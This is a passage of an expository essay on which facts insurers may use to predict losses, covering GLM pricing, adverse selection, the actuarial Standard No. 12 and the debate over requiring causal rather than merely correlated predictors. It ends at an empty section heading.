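# Justifying Predictive Decisions About People Beyond Accuracy

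## How insurers predict losses and what can be asked of a predictor

Many decisions about people depend on a forecast. Lenders estimate whether applicants will repay, parole boards estimate whether prisoners will offend again, and insurers estimate how much customers' claims will cost. These decision-makers must choose which facts about a person to use, and a fact that improves the forecast may still seem a poor reason to treat someone worse. A *justification standard* is a rule about what a decision-maker must show, besides predictive accuracy, before using a fact about a person to make a decision about them. Insurance is a good place to study these standards because life insurers were already using forecasts to set prices for strangers in the nineteenth century, and actuaries, who calculate insurers' prices, have argued in print for decades about what must support a forecast.

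An insurance policy swaps an uncertain loss for a fixed price, which the insurer has to set before anyone knows what will happen. The American Academy of Actuaries' *Risk Classification Statement of Principles* explained in 1980 that insurers mostly observe groups of similar people and relate the price to the group's average loss. An insurer could instead rely on judgment alone, or observe each customer's own losses for years, but individual observation doesn't work for life insurance because the only claim comes when the customer dies.

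### From classes to prices

In *risk classification*, an insurer sorts people or property into groups by expected cost so that it can charge each group accordingly. According to Finger's textbook chapter *Risk Classification*, drafted in 1988, the actuary calculates a price for the group and assumes that it applies to every member.

Insurers base prices on the *expected loss*, the average claim cost they predict for a person or group. To calculate it, an actuary multiplies the cost of each possible outcome by its probability and adds the results. A driver with a 1 in 20 chance of a claim costing 8,000, and otherwise no claim, has an expected loss of 400. *Rating variables* are the recorded facts that change the price, such as a driver's age, the model year of a car or the construction of a house. The insurer usually starts from a base rate and multiplies it by a factor for each variable,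 so a speeding conviction might add 10 percent whatever the starting price. Real premiums also cover expenses and profit, which the examples here leave out.

Most American insurers of cars and homes find those factors with a *generalized linear model*, or GLM. A GLM multiplies each variable by a weight and adds the results to a constant. A link function then connects this sum to the expected value of the target, which is the quantity to predict, such as the number of claims per car or the cost of a claim. Insurers nearly always choose the logarithm as the link, so that ln(expected value) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ and so on. Undoing the logarithm turns the sum into a product of factors. Software searches for the weights that make the losses recorded in past claims most probable. *Generalized Linear Models for Insurance Rating* (Goldburd, Khare and colleagues, 2020) gives an invented example that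 predicts the cost of a claim, with a constant of 5.8, a weight of 0.1 for each year of age and a weight of −0.15 for being married. For a married driver of 25, the sum is 5.8 + 2.5 − 0.15 = 8.15, and e raised to that power is about 3,463. Apart from rounding, this equals a base amount of 330.30 multiplied by 12.182 for being 25 and 0.861 for being married. If such drivers make one claim in twenty years, their expected loss is about 173 a year.

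Fitting the variables together matters because they are correlated. *Basic Ratemaking*, a textbook from the Casualty Actuarial Society, shows this with made-up data on three territories. In one of them, the true cost of insuring a house was 63 percent of the cost in the base territory, but comparing raw averages gave 75 percent because that territory had more than its share of expensive houses. A GLM can correct for differences such as house value only if the actuary includes them in the model.

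### Adverse selection

Insurers sort people by risk because an insurer that charges everyone the same price can lose its low-risk customers to a rival that sorts them. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 drivers, half with an expected loss of 400 and half with 800, and charges everyone 600. Premiums and claims both come to 600,000, so the insurer breaks even, with each low-risk driver paying 200 more than their expected loss and each high-risk driver paying 200 less. Then a rival learns to tell the two groups apart and offers the low-risk drivers a price of 400, and they leave. The first insurer still collects 600 from each of the 500 drivers who stay, but their claims average 800, so it loses 200 on each, or 100,000 in all. If it raises its price to 800, it breaks even again, but the two groups now pay different prices anyway, and the insurer has lost money and half its customers.

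*Adverse selection* is this tendency of high-risk people to buy, and low-risk people to leave, when the insurer charges everyone the same. The Casualty Actuarial Society works through a slower example in which only one customer in ten shops around each year. An insurer with 50,000 customers charges them all 180, though half cost it 230 each and half cost it 130. It loses 250,000 in the first year. By the fifth year, it has raised its price to about 197 and is still losing money.

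In the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, some American assessment societies sold life insurance without charging older members more. Younger members left for cheaper competitors or went without insurance, the price rose for those who remained, and more of them left. The American Academy of Actuaries' 2011 *Risk Classification Monograph* reports that, much later, some life insurers suffered in a similar way when they kept charging smokers and non-smokers the same price after most of their competitors had begun to offer non-smokers a discount.

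The insurer's loss does not depend on why half the drivers cost less. It would have lost the same money whether the rival had found them by mileage or by shoe size. Competition therefore rewards insurers for predicting costs, whether or not they can explain them.

Customers must also be able to go elsewhere. The American Academy of Actuaries accepted in 1980 that broad classes, even a single class for everybody, can work where insurance is compulsory and buyers cannot choose between insurers. A law that stops every insurer from using a variable also stops the rival from using it to make its offer of 400, though low-risk drivers may still buy less cover, or none if the law lets them. So adverse selection is a strong reason why one insurer acting alone cannot ignore a good predictor, but a weaker reason for letting the whole industry use it.

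### What accuracy means for a group

A forecast for a group is accurate when the average loss it predicts is close to the group's actual average loss. The flat price of 600 was perfectly accurate for the 1,000 drivers as a whole, so actuaries also want a model to separate groups with low losses from groups with high losses. *Regulatory Review of Predictive Models* (2020), from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), describes a common check, the quantile plot, for the state officials who review insurers' prices. The actuary ranks customers by predicted loss, divides the ranking into groups of equal size, and compares the average prediction with the average outcome in each group.

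The average loss for a class of drivers is a poor guide to what any one member will claim. Suppose an insurer covers 500 low-risk drivers, who each have a 1 in 20 chance of making a claim in a year, and 500 high-risk drivers, who each have a 1 in 10 chance. Every claim costs 8,000, and nobody makes more than one a year. In a typical year, about 25 of the low-risk drivers and 50 of the high-risk drivers will claim. Prices of 400 and 800 exactly match the expected losses, yet about 450 of the 500 drivers who pay 800 will make no claim. The American Academy of Actuaries called this overlap between classes statistically inevitable, and held that it is "both impossible and unnecessary to predict experience for individual risks".

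*From GLMs to Comprehensive Insurance Pricing* (Chalk, Deacon and colleagues, 2025) measures the gap between correct predictions and actual outcomes in simulated car-insurance data, where the correct prediction for each record is known. It uses pseudo-R², a score that is zero for a model that gives everyone the average and one for a model that predicts every actual outcome. The correct predictions scored 0.051, and almost all the remaining variation in outcomes was due to chance.

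A driver's expected loss is the expected loss of people who share certain recorded facts with her, and someone chose those facts. More successful forecasting would not remove this difficulty. If the insurer splits its expensive class by mileage, it might find that the low-mileage half costs 600 per driver and the high-mileage half 1,000. The old price of 800 was accurate for the whole class, and the new prices are accurate for the two halves, but a low-mileage driver's price has fallen from 800 to 600 without any change in her.

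The insurer also cannot keep dividing people into smaller classes until each person has their own. Chalk and colleagues imagine ten cars of a very rare make, each with a different insurer, one of which has an accident. If each insurer relies on its own data for that make, one will predict a claim every year and the other nine will predict that there will never be one. The forecasts are correct on average across the ten insurers, but each forecast is useless.

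### Four questions about a predictor

People who object to a rating variable may be asking any of four questions, and a good answer to one does not answer the others.

To test whether a variable predicts losses, the actuary checks that losses differ between its levels by more than chance would produce, and that the difference holds from year to year. Goldburd and colleagues warn that a worthless variable will pass the customary statistical threshold one time in twenty. An insurer that tries 200 worthless variables should therefore expect about ten of them to look useful.

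Two things are correlated when they tend to vary together. One causes the other when changing the first would change the second. For example, installing a sump pump, which clears water from a basement, reduces the expected water damage. A variable that predicts an outcome without causing it is a *marker*. Insurers often use markers because the cause is hard to measure. A surgeon's skill presumably affects how often patients sue, but no insurer can measure it objectively, so malpractice insurers look at years of experience and board certification, though the certificate itself does not make a surgeon more skilled. Actuaries have had to settle in their professional standards whether a marker is good enough.

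*Can its link to the outcome be explained?* The NAIC uses the term *rational explanation* for a plausible account, clear to an educated layperson, of why a variable relates to loss. The account doesn't have to prove cause. If claims records showed that drivers with red upholstery crashed more often, an insurer could use upholstery color to predict losses but couldn't explain the link. By contrast, the American Academy of Actuaries gave the example of living in a river valley, which it thought "would not seem to cause" a flood claim but is plainly related to the hazard. Yet a family that moves uphill does lower its chance of a flood, so the example shows how loosely people in this debate can use the word "cause" and why it helps to keep explanation separate from causation.

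Whether an insurer may use a predictor at all is a legal and moral question that claims data cannot settle. Data from a device that records how someone drives could predict losses very well, for reasons anyone can understand, but insurers still need the driver's consent to use it. Some American states forbid pricing by sex. Variables that carry information about a forbidden trait raise the same question indirectly.

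A driver's age does well on some of the four questions and poorly on others. It predicts expected costs, which are typically highest for teenagers, fall through the twenties and thirties, and rise again in old age. Age itself probably does not cause collisions. Inexperience does, and later perhaps slower reactions, but age is an imperfect marker of both, so someone who first learns to drive at 40 may get the price of a practiced driver. The link between age and losses is easy to explain, and most people believe it without seeing a table. Some jurisdictions bar age as a rating variable even though it predicts losses, and nobody can control their age. Annual mileage does better on all four questions, but the Casualty Actuarial Society reports that some insurers leave it out because customers cannot estimate it well and insurers have had no cheap way to check it.

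### Justifying a variable, a model and a decision

The four questions concern a single variable. An insurer may also have to defend the whole model or the price it quoted to one person. The NAIC asks state reviewers to look at the individual inputs, the model with its data and assumptions, and how the insurer can explain price changes to individual consumers.

A model can be bad even when each of its variables is reasonable, because the actuary may have fitted noise or counted the same thing twice. A model that predicts well can also be hard to explain. Tree-based machine-learning models, which divide customers by a long series of splits, can predict somewhat better than a GLM. On American aircraft-accident data, Chalk and colleagues got a pseudo-R² of 0.165 from a tree-based model and 0.140 from a baseline GLM. They add that an insurer that sets prices with a tree-based model will find it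 hard to explain in simple terms why a policy costs what it does.

With a GLM, that last explanation is at least possible. The NAIC supplies a sample form about an invented Las Vegas household whose $550 car premium is due to rise by $165, before a cap halves the increase. Of the $165, $66 is attributed to the age of the 25-year-old man on the policy, about $62 to the deductible, $27 to the ZIP code and $10 to the household's Honda. The household can see which facts changed its price, but the form does not address whether ZIP code should be a pricing variable at all.

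Machine learning and artificial intelligence have already had a significant impact on risk classification, according to the background notes to the Actuarial Standards Board's *Risk Classification (for All Practice Areas)*, a proposed revision of the American professional standard that was open for comment until May 2024. An AI system that assesses a person from a whole file or conversation may also rely on facts and inferences that nobody listed as variables beforehand. Someone then has to ask again which of them need a cause, an explanation or permission before they count against that person.

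## Statistical relationship as a sufficient justification

American actuaries decided in 1980 that an insurer may use a variable to predict losses without proving that it causes them, and the professional standard they must follow today has the same rule. The main requirement is that actuaries must show that the variable is related to losses. It should also be measurable, practical and legal.

### The 1980 Statement of Principles

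The American Academy of Actuaries wrote its *Risk Classification Statement of Principles* with private, voluntary insurance in mind. A committee sent a draft to every member in the autumn of 1979. The following year, Bartley Munson told a panel of actuaries that the committee was revising it for approval in June. The final version gives risk classification three purposes: to keep insurers solvent, to be fair, and to let economic incentives work so that insurers will want to offer cover widely.

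The committee used "fairness" to mean that price differences between classes should reflect differences in expected cost, with no intended subsidy from one class to another. This view is called *actuarial fairness*. Finger gives the example of one group that costs $100 to insure and another that costs $200. He argues that it is fair to charge them $100 and $200 because that is the cost of what each group receives. He acknowledges that there are other ideas of fairness, and gives the example of income tax, which people pay according to their means.

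The committee regarded a known cause as a bonus, because it thought that a proven cause gives people more confidence that a pattern will last and makes the public more willing to accept the variable. But it thought that proving a cause statistically is usually impossible in insurance, and concluded that "Causality cannot, therefore, be made a requirement". It asked only that a characteristic be neither obscure nor irrelevant to the insurance. It also regarded customers' control over a characteristic as a bonus, not a requirement. A discount for sprinklers may lead to fewer fires, but customers can often fake the characteristics they control.

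However, public acceptability was one of the committee's five basic principles. The committee wanted insurers to respect privacy and use clearly relevant data, though it admitted that social values are hard to ascertain, vary between groups and change over time. So in 1980 a correlation was not quite enough. An insurer that set prices by the color of a car's upholstery might have failed this principle even with excellent data, because the color is not clearly relevant.

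### What Standard No. 12 requires

The Actuarial Standards Board, whose standards bind actuaries working in the United States, adopted its first standard on risk classification, No. 12, in 1989, at a time when insurers' methods were becoming more complex and drawing more public scrutiny. The board replaced the text in December 2005, and the new version was still in force in mid-2026. At that point, the board's list of exposure drafts included a proposed replacement that would call for a rational explanation.

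Under the main test, in Section 3.2.1, actuaries should select characteristics that are related to expected outcomes. They demonstrate the relationship by showing that variation in "actual or reasonably anticipated experience" correlates with the characteristic, and they may use statistical analysis, clinical experience or expert opinion to do so. Sometimes they may infer the relationship without demonstrating it. The board's example is a driver with seriously impaired, uncorrected vision.

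The words "reasonably anticipated" in this test let an actuary use a variable before there are any losses to analyze. In its *Life Products Committee Perspective on Travel Underwriting* (2006), the American Academy of Actuaries relied on those words to defend life insurers that charged more, or refused cover, because of foreign travel. The Academy argued that when data on deaths are scarce, as at the start of an epidemic or a civil war, an actuary could infer a higher risk from clinical studies of a new virus or from a government's assessment of the country. It also argued that several past trips to a dangerous place could count against an applicant who says she will not go back, since people who have gone often are more likely to go again. The past trips would then serve as a marker for future travel, even though they would not themselves cause her death.

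Under Section 3.2.2, on causality, the actuary should select characteristics related to expected outcomes but does not have to establish cause and effect to use them.

Under section 3.2.3, on objectivity, a characteristic should rest on facts that an insurer can readily verify and a customer cannot easily manipulate. For example, "vision corrected to no better than 20/100" is objective enough to use, unlike "blindness". The rule protects customers from an underwriter's hunches, but it can also lead insurers to use markers instead of causes. Finger reports that car underwriters often talk about maturity and responsibility in young drivers. Nobody can define those qualities consistently, so insurers use age, sex and marital status instead.

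Section 3.2.4, on practicality, allows an actuary to leave out a good predictor if it costs too much to record. Finger gives a hypothetical example in which low-mileage drivers cost $80 a year to insure, average drivers $100 and high-mileage drivers $125, and collecting and checking mileage costs another $20 per driver. Prices based on mileage would be $100, $120 and $145. If the three groups were equally large, a flat price would be about $102, so even the low-mileage drivers would save only about $2 a year.

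The same section mentions whether people will accept the use of a characteristic, and whether a different characteristic would produce equivalent results. Acceptability was a basic principle in 1980, but by 2005 it was listed among practical considerations, alongside administrative cost. The 2005 text also no longer included the requirement that a characteristic be neither obscure nor irrelevant. Read literally, it would let an insurer use upholstery color if the correlation held up and the color was cheap to check and legal to use.

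The board also did not set a minimum strength for the correlation. The American Academy of Actuaries' *An Actuarial View of Correlation and Causation* (2022) acknowledges that the profession has no widely accepted threshold, and that any threshold would be simple to apply but arbitrary. The lack of a threshold is a weakness in a rule that makes correlation the main test, because an insurer that tries enough worthless variables will find some that pass.

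Canadian actuaries have treated No. 12 as relevant to their own pricing work because their institute collaborates with the American bodies. For Britain and Australia, the clearest comparison is disability law. Britain's Equality Act 2010 and Australia's Disability Discrimination Act 1992 both let an insurer treat a disabled person less favorably based on information it can reasonably rely on, if the treatment is also reasonable. Both acts therefore require a judgment that goes beyond the data, though not proof of cause.

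### How actuaries argued over the 2005 text

The board received 22 comment letters on its draft and published a summary of them with its replies. Some commenters worried about having to establish cause and effect, while others thought the draft did not go far enough on causality. The task force revising the draft answered that actuaries who can demonstrate a cause may appropriately include the demonstration, but that significant relationships exist where nobody can demonstrate one. Section 3.2.2 reflects only the second point.

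The task force had also asked whether it was right to leave out the words "equitable" and "fair", and most respondents thought so. The board included both words anyway, but defined them narrowly, for use with rates. Under this definition, rates are equitable if their differences reflect material differences in expected cost. The published replies concede that there is "no general agreement" on what makes a classification system equitable or discrimination fair, and the board did not claim to have settled the question.

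One writer wanted a section on public and social policy. The task force called such considerations essential to how the public views the profession, but rejected the section because it thought they did not belong in a standard on the actuarial side of risk classification. It also did not adopt another writer's suggestion that actuaries should choose characteristics that would avoid controversy and lawsuits.

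This leaves the moral question to lawmakers, some of whom have banned postal codes as a variable for certain kinds of insurance. Often, though, lawmakers have deferred to actuarial principles, so an actuary who consults the law for the moral limits of her work may be referred back to those principles. The board observed that the legal test had hardly changed for decades and let insurers classify people on "sound actuarial principles" and in line with actual or reasonably anticipated experience. A California law that took effect in 2006 forbids life insurers to reject applicants solely because of lawful travel, but then allows them to do so on sound actuarial principles. Several of the letter-writers reported that the 1989 standard had been very useful in court, and one wanted a stronger version so that judges would give actuaries' testimony more weight.

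### The social criteria in the actuaries' textbook

Finger considers the public's objections more fully. His chapter in the textbook *Foundations of Casualty Actuarial Science* includes "social" criteria for choosing rating variables, among them privacy, causality, controllability and affordability. He takes each concern seriously but doubts that any of them works as a rule.

On privacy, he imagines an insurer that sets prices by psychological profile. The profile might predict claims very well, but many customers would pay more elsewhere to avoid disclosing it, so the insurer could get too little business. The market would then partly protect privacy, as a moral rule would, at least for people who can afford the more expensive policy.

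Basing premiums on variables people can control gives them a reason to prevent losses, as when a discount persuades a shopkeeper to install a burglar alarm. But Finger says there are few such variables. Most drivers take some driver training, so a discount for it distinguishes very few people from the rest. A company can choose where to build a refinery, but it cannot move it when the premium goes up.

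He is less dismissive of causality than section 3.2.2. He calls it a valuable concept and thinks causal variables probably predict better, but he finds it hard to say which variables are causal. Mileage looks like a cause of accidents, yet driving at night, in a crowded city or when drunk may matter more than distance. If regulators banned every non-causal variable, insurers would have an incentive to look for causal variables. They might find none that was also measurable, cheap and acceptable, and would then have to choose between using a non-causal marker and using nothing.

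The complaint about affordability is different because it concerns who ends up paying. Car insurance often costs most in cities, where critics say most poor people live, and many states require drivers to buy liability cover. Finger calls these critics inconsistent because they reject correlation as a ground for setting prices but are alarmed by a correlation between low incomes and high premiums. The two positions are consistent, because a correlation is the right evidence for showing that poor people pay more, and showing this doesn't involve using anyone's poverty to predict their behavior.

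### Does a fair price have to match expected loss?

The argument that a statistical relationship is sufficient has three premises. First, a fair price matches expected loss. Second, insurers that ignore differences in expected loss put their solvency and the supply of insurance at risk. Third, proof of cause is rarely available, so requiring it would exclude most of the variables that keep prices accurate. If these premises are true, an actuary can justify using a variable by demonstrating its statistical relationship to loss.

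The philosopher Norman Daniels disputed the premise about fairness in *Insurability and the HIV Epidemic* (1990), which discusses insurers' treatment of people at high risk of AIDS. He argued that actuarial fairness is not the same as moral fairness. Equating the two assumes that people are entitled to profit from their good health and should bear the cost of their bad health. Daniels thought this assumption too controversial to take for granted, especially in health insurance, which exists to get care to people who need it. Xavier Landes raised a similar doubt about insurance in general in *How Fair Is Actuarial Fairness?* (2015). Policyholders cooperate by pooling their risks, and an accurate estimate of each person's expected loss doesn't settle how they should share the costs.

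Finger's main reply to critics is that their objections, except those about affordability, depend on accuracy. Someone who complains that a careful young man pays the same premium as a reckless one evidently thinks that a price should match the person's own risk, and the remedy is to use more variables. This answers that complaint well, but it doesn't answer Daniels, who could accept that the insurer's forecast is perfect and still object to the price.

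The profession has a better answer in the scope of the 1980 Statement. The committee was writing about voluntary private insurance, and it accepted that in government programs the benefits a class receives need not match what that class pays in. Frees and Huang (2021), in *The Discriminating (Pricing) Actuary*, trace many disputes about fairness to this difference. People who see insurance as an economic commodity, as insurers' employees often do, tend to think risk classification is morally appropriate. Attitudes change when insurance is mandatory or nearly so, because it becomes more of a social good. Charging by expected cost seems unobjectionable for a policy on a pleasure boat, but it needs a further argument for health cover and compulsory car insurance. Standard No. 12 applies to all of them and does not provide that argument.

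Actuarial fairness can also protect customers, as American consumer advocates recognized in 2021. The Casualty Actuarial Society had voted in December 2020 to rescind its 1988 ratemaking principles, which define an acceptable rate as a sound estimate of the expected future costs of an individual risk transfer. Insurance Journal reported that J. Robert Hunter, a consumer advocate, feared this would allow price optimization, in which an insurer considers how much a customer shops around. Critics said the practice hurts poor people and people of color, who tend to shop around less. State regulators also objected, and the society reinstated the principles in May 2021. Its president denied that price optimization had been part of the discussion. The cost-based principle gives a customer grounds to object if an insurer sets her price using a fact that predicts how much she will tolerate paying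 but not how much she will claim. Critics who think fairness requires more than matching prices to expected losses may still want to keep that match as a minimum requirement.

### Does ignoring differences threaten solvency?

If only one insurer ignores a good predictor, it can lose its low-risk customers, but the danger is smaller when the law bars all insurers from using that predictor. According to Wykle's working paper *Risk Classification–Cost v Efficiency* (2023), adverse selection requires customers to know more about their own risk than insurers do, and to be able and willing to change what they buy as a result. These conditions are plausible in health insurance, since people constantly get feedback about their own health, but Wykle argues that they are much less plausible in some other kinds of insurance.

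In *Some Novel Perspectives on Risk Classification*, the actuary R. Guy Thomas goes further. He reports that studies often have difficulty finding adverse selection in practice, and argues that some adverse selection can be good for the public. He proposes that policymakers look at *loss coverage*, roughly the share of the population's expected losses that insurance pays for. Suppose 1,000 people could each buy $100,000 of life insurance for a year. Of these, 800 have a 1 percent chance of dying that year and 200 have a 4 percent chance, so we expect eight deaths in each group. Insurers that price by risk charge the two groups $1,000 and $4,000 per person, and half of each group buys. Insurance then covers eight of the 16 expected deaths.

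Now suppose the law requires a single price. Only 300 of the low-risk people buy insurance, but 150 of the high-risk people do. Nine deaths are now expected among the insured, so a price of $2,000 covers the claims. Insurance covers fewer people, 450 instead of 500, but more of the losses. The result depends on how many low-risk people leave. If only 100 of them stay, the break-even price rises to $2,800 and insurance covers just seven expected deaths. So adverse selection can do real damage, but someone has to estimate how much in each market, and its mere possibility cannot justify using every accurate variable.

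Finger's reply concerns what insurers do when the law forbids a distinction. If one group costs $50 and another $150, and both must pay $100, the cheaper group pays what he calls a tax in kind. Insurers may also avoid selling to the expensive group, which pushes its members into special pools for people no insurer wants. A regulator who bans a variable should expect to deal with these serious problems, but they are not the same as insolvency. The Actuarial Standards Board gives the example of a system that ignores sex, and suggests that the actuary test the system's long-term viability by analyzing men and women separately.

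Kenneth Abraham, a legal scholar, argued in *Efficiency and Fairness in Insurance Risk Classification* (1985) that the benefits of assessing risk accurately compete with insurance's other function, which is to spread risk. When the rival insurer in the earlier example sorted 1,000 drivers into two classes, it changed who paid for the claims, but the total was still 600,000 a year. Sorting would have reduced that total only if the new prices had led some people to drive less or drive more carefully. Finger counts the loss of such incentives among the drawbacks of banning variables. But drivers cannot change their age in response to a premium. The argument from incentives favors variables that people can control, and the profession declined to require that variables be controllable.

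### Does the difficulty of proving causes settle the matter?

In its 2022 paper on causation, the American Academy of Actuaries explains why insurers rarely have proof of it. The most trusted method is the randomized trial, in which researchers assign people to a treatment by chance and compare the results. Insurers cannot randomly assign traits such as age, so they use models that find patterns in past claims, where many things vary at once. The Academy describes a 17-year-old who loses control of a car at night in the rain. Darkness, rain and inexperience may each have contributed, and each is correlated with accidents, but a predictive model cannot show that any of them is a cause. The Academy says that even driving experience, a variable that almost everyone accepts, might fail a strict causal test.

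This is a strong objection to demanding proof, but a weaker one to demanding some evidence. The Academy notes in its own paper that natural experiments, in which events outside researchers' control separate similar people, can answer causal questions when a trial is impossible. Section 3.2.2 does not require an actuary to report what is known about the cause and how confident she is, but she could do so without having to prove it.

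Applying the statistical test also requires judgment. Regina Austin, a law professor, argued in *The Insurance Classification Controversy* (1983) that insurers' classes reflect social hierarchies and help to reinforce them, although insurers present the classes as plain facts about risk. Some of the actuarial profession's own statements support part of her argument. The 1980 committee wrote that someone has to choose the characteristics before the data come in, that there is often no clearly best set, and that the usual ones reflect "both observed fact and informed judgment". Under Standard No. 12, actuaries should consider what is customary in the industry. Even when a chosen variable predicts losses, the correlation does not explain why insurers collected that fact about people instead of another.

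The profession's answer is that competition corrects poor choices, because an insurer with better variables wins the better customers. The 1980 committee agreed, but added that markets are seldom perfectly competitive. Competition can also eliminate a useless variable, but it will keep one that predicts claims for unexplained reasons, as credit scores did. Insurance Journal's *Actuaries Have Special Role When Explaining Credit Scores and Losses* (2007) reported that credit scores had strong statistical support but remained under attack because nobody was sure why they predicted claims, and that the dispute was calling Standard No. 12 into question.

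## The demand that a predictor be a cause

Many critics of insurers' prices want the insurer to show that a variable helps cause the claims it predicts, not just that it correlates with them. This demand is the *causal requirement*. American actuaries rejected it in 1980, mainly because they thought causes were too hard to prove. But a rule can be good even if it is hard to follow, and whether this one is good depends heavily on what counts as a cause.

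### What counts as a cause

Many statisticians and philosophers define X as a cause of Y if altering X in the right way would alter Y. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* illustrates the idea with a barometer. Falling air pressure produces both a low reading and a storm, so anyone who sees a low reading should expect a storm. But pushing the needle down with a finger will not bring one on. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, P(storm | reading = low) is higher than P(storm), while P(storm | do(reading = low)) equals P(storm). The "do" means that the reading was set, not just observed.

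The words "in the right way" rule out changes that reach the outcome by another route. If an experimenter pushes the barometer needle down whenever she notices the pressure falling, storms will follow, but only because she is tracking the pressure. Patients who take a useless pill may recover because being treated encourages them. An *intervention*, in the technical sense, changes one variable and affects the outcome only through that variable. It need not be a human act, or even something people could do. Nobody can move the moon, but we can say its gravity causes the tides because we know from physics how the tides would change if it moved. So an insurer can meet the causal requirement without experimenting on its customers, if it has good evidence of what such an experiment would show.

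A variable can also be a cause in one sense and not in another. Suppose better brakes would prevent ten crashes a year among 1,000 drivers who kept their old habits, but drivers with better brakes follow the car in front more closely, which causes ten extra crashes. Fitting the brakes makes no difference overall, so they are not a *total cause* of the number of crashes. They are still a *direct cause*, because fitting them would lower the number if the drivers' habits were held fixed.

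### Strict and loose forms of the requirement

The strictest form of this demand allows only direct causes. The Actuarial Association of Europe's *Insurance pricing discrimination causality and fairness* (2023) reserves the term "risk factor" for features that have a direct causal effect on claims. But whether a cause is direct depends on which other variables are included. Driver training may be a direct cause of fewer claims if the insurer records nothing about skill, but an indirect cause if it does. A rule that allows only direct causes could therefore ban a variable because the insurer had learned something else about its customers.

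A looser form accepts any cause of the claim, however indirect. The loosest accepts a marker if the insurer can name a known cause it stands for and show that the two are correlated. Driver's age would pass this loosest form as a marker of inexperience, and so would a surgeon's board certification if there were evidence that it correlates with skill. Upholstery color would fail all three forms.

### A marker that stops working

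Suppose that high-mileage drivers have a 10 percent chance of claiming in a year and low-mileage drivers 5 percent. An insurer covers 3,000 drivers and cannot check their mileage, but it does know which of them carry a loyalty card from a chain of fuel stations. Of the 1,000 cardholders, 80 percent are high-mileage drivers. Of the 2,000 others, 20 percent are. The two groups then claim at these rates:

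- Cardholders: 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 5% = 9%
- Everyone else: 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 5% = 6%

If every claim costs 8,000, the expected losses are 720 and 480, and a statistical test on enough drivers would confirm the difference year after year. But the card is only a marker of high mileage. High-mileage drivers claim equally often with or without a card, so an insurer that could record mileage would gain nothing from also recording the card.

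Now the chain scraps its old scheme and posts new cards to 1,000 of the drivers at random. Forty percent of all 3,000 drivers have high mileage, and the same is now true of both the drivers with a card and the drivers without one. Both groups therefore claim at 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 5% = 7%. The card no longer predicts claims, but mileage still does, because high-mileage drivers claim at 10 percent and the others at 5 percent.

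An insurer that kept its old prices would charge cardholders 160 too much and everyone else 80 too little. It would not notice this in its total accounts, because 1,000 overcharges of 160 exactly offset 2,000 undercharges of 80. It would have to compare the two groups' claims, and a rival might take the cardholders before it had enough claims to be sure.

### Does a cause predict more reliably?

The example illustrates the usual scientific argument for the causal requirement, that causes keep predicting when conditions change. A theorem supports this argument. If a model includes all the direct causes of an outcome, and the way they produce the outcome stays the same, then a prediction from those causes has the smallest worst-case error, however much the variables themselves shift.

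Those are demanding conditions, and in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024) Nastl and Hardt tested whether the advantage appears in ordinary data about people. They used 16 prediction tasks, including income, unemployment, hospital deaths and voting. For each task, they used existing research to pick out the recorded facts that almost certainly influence the outcome. They trained models on some groups of people and tested them on others. The diabetes task divided people by race and had 25 recorded facts. Nastl and Hardt counted four of these as clear causes: education, past smoking, sex and marital status. They classed high blood pressure and heart disease as effects of diabetes.

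In all 16 tasks, models that used every available fact were more accurate in the new groups than models restricted to causes. They also lost no more accuracy than the restricted models when applied to a new group. Adding effects of the outcome to the causes also improved accuracy. Some of the gains were small. In the diabetes task, the choice of facts changed accuracy in the new group by at most about one percentage point.

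Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, replied that these data sets did not contain the kind of change that causal models are good for. Many of the non-causal facts had almost the same relationship with the outcome in every group. The relationships of some supposed causes, such as place of birth and race in the income data, changed a great deal, which suggests that Nastl and Hardt had misclassified them or that there were unrecorded causes. Machlanski and colleagues then simulated data with one causal variable and several non-causal ones. The model that used all the variables predicted better when the non-causal relationships stayed the same in the test data, but the model that used only the cause predicted better when those relationships reversed.

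The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Both accept that causes predict better when non-causal relationships shift a lot, and that in practice those relationships can be quite stable. Doctors predict illnesses from symptoms, which are effects of the illness, and measles is unlikely to stop producing spots. Insurers also fall far short of the theorem's conditions, since they never record every cause of a crash. Even mileage could mislead them if high-mileage drivers moved from city streets to motorways and their claim rate fell to 7 percent.

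So the argument from stability supports a demand for evidence that a relationship will last. Knowing the cause is one kind of evidence, and it can help in ways that a long run of good data can't. An insurer that knows the card works as a predictor only because it is correlated with mileage can foresee what a new card scheme will do. But an actuary could draw on causal knowledge without excluding every predictor that is not a cause. *Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability* (2024) describes medical researchers who choose predictors from a diagram of causes and effects. Some accept only causes of the disease. Others also accept its direct effects and the other causes of those effects, because all these variables together contain everything the remaining variables could add.

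### Incentives, responsibility and chance findings

Prices based on causes can also prevent losses. A driver who pays by the mile has a reason to drive less, and if she does, she will probably have fewer accidents. Under the loyalty-card prices, she could save 240 by cutting up her card without reducing accidents. Prices prevent accidents only if the total effect of the change they reward is fewer accidents. A discount for the better brakes in the earlier example would fail this test because the brakes prevent no crashes overall.

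Like any argument from incentives, this argument favors only variables that people can control, and people can't control their genes. It also doesn't show that insurers should drop a marker when they have no controllable cause to replace it. A marker with no effect on behavior harms incentives only if customers waste effort trying to change it.

Some people defend the requirement by arguing that nobody should pay for a loss they do not help cause. The 200 low-mileage cardholders can fairly make this complaint. Each pays 720, although her expected loss is 400, because other cardholders drive a lot. If the insurer could price by mileage, the complaint would disappear.

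But the causes of a person's risk are not always choices. A nurse who drives 60 miles to a night shift because she cannot afford to live near the hospital causes much of her own risk, and many people would hesitate to hold her responsible for it. Someone with a dangerous gene is even less responsible. The argument from responsibility therefore needs a rule about choices, and the causal requirement is a poor substitute because it allows unchosen causes. The loosest form of the requirement doesn't even address the cardholders' complaint, because it would allow the card as a marker of a known cause.

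The remaining argument for requiring a cause is that it excludes most variables that pass a statistical test by chance. If an insurer tests 200 worthless variables at the customary 5% threshold, about ten will pass. An easier way to exclude them is to test those ten on new data at the same threshold, where on average only 0.5 would pass again. Retesting also avoids relying on people's judgment about causes, which is a weak safeguard because a clever analyst can invent a causal story for almost anything. But retesting would not exclude the loyalty card, because its link to claims was never a coincidence.

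Only the argument from stability comes close to supporting a general rule that predictors must be causes, and even it supports the rule only as a way of getting evidence.

### Age and sex as causes

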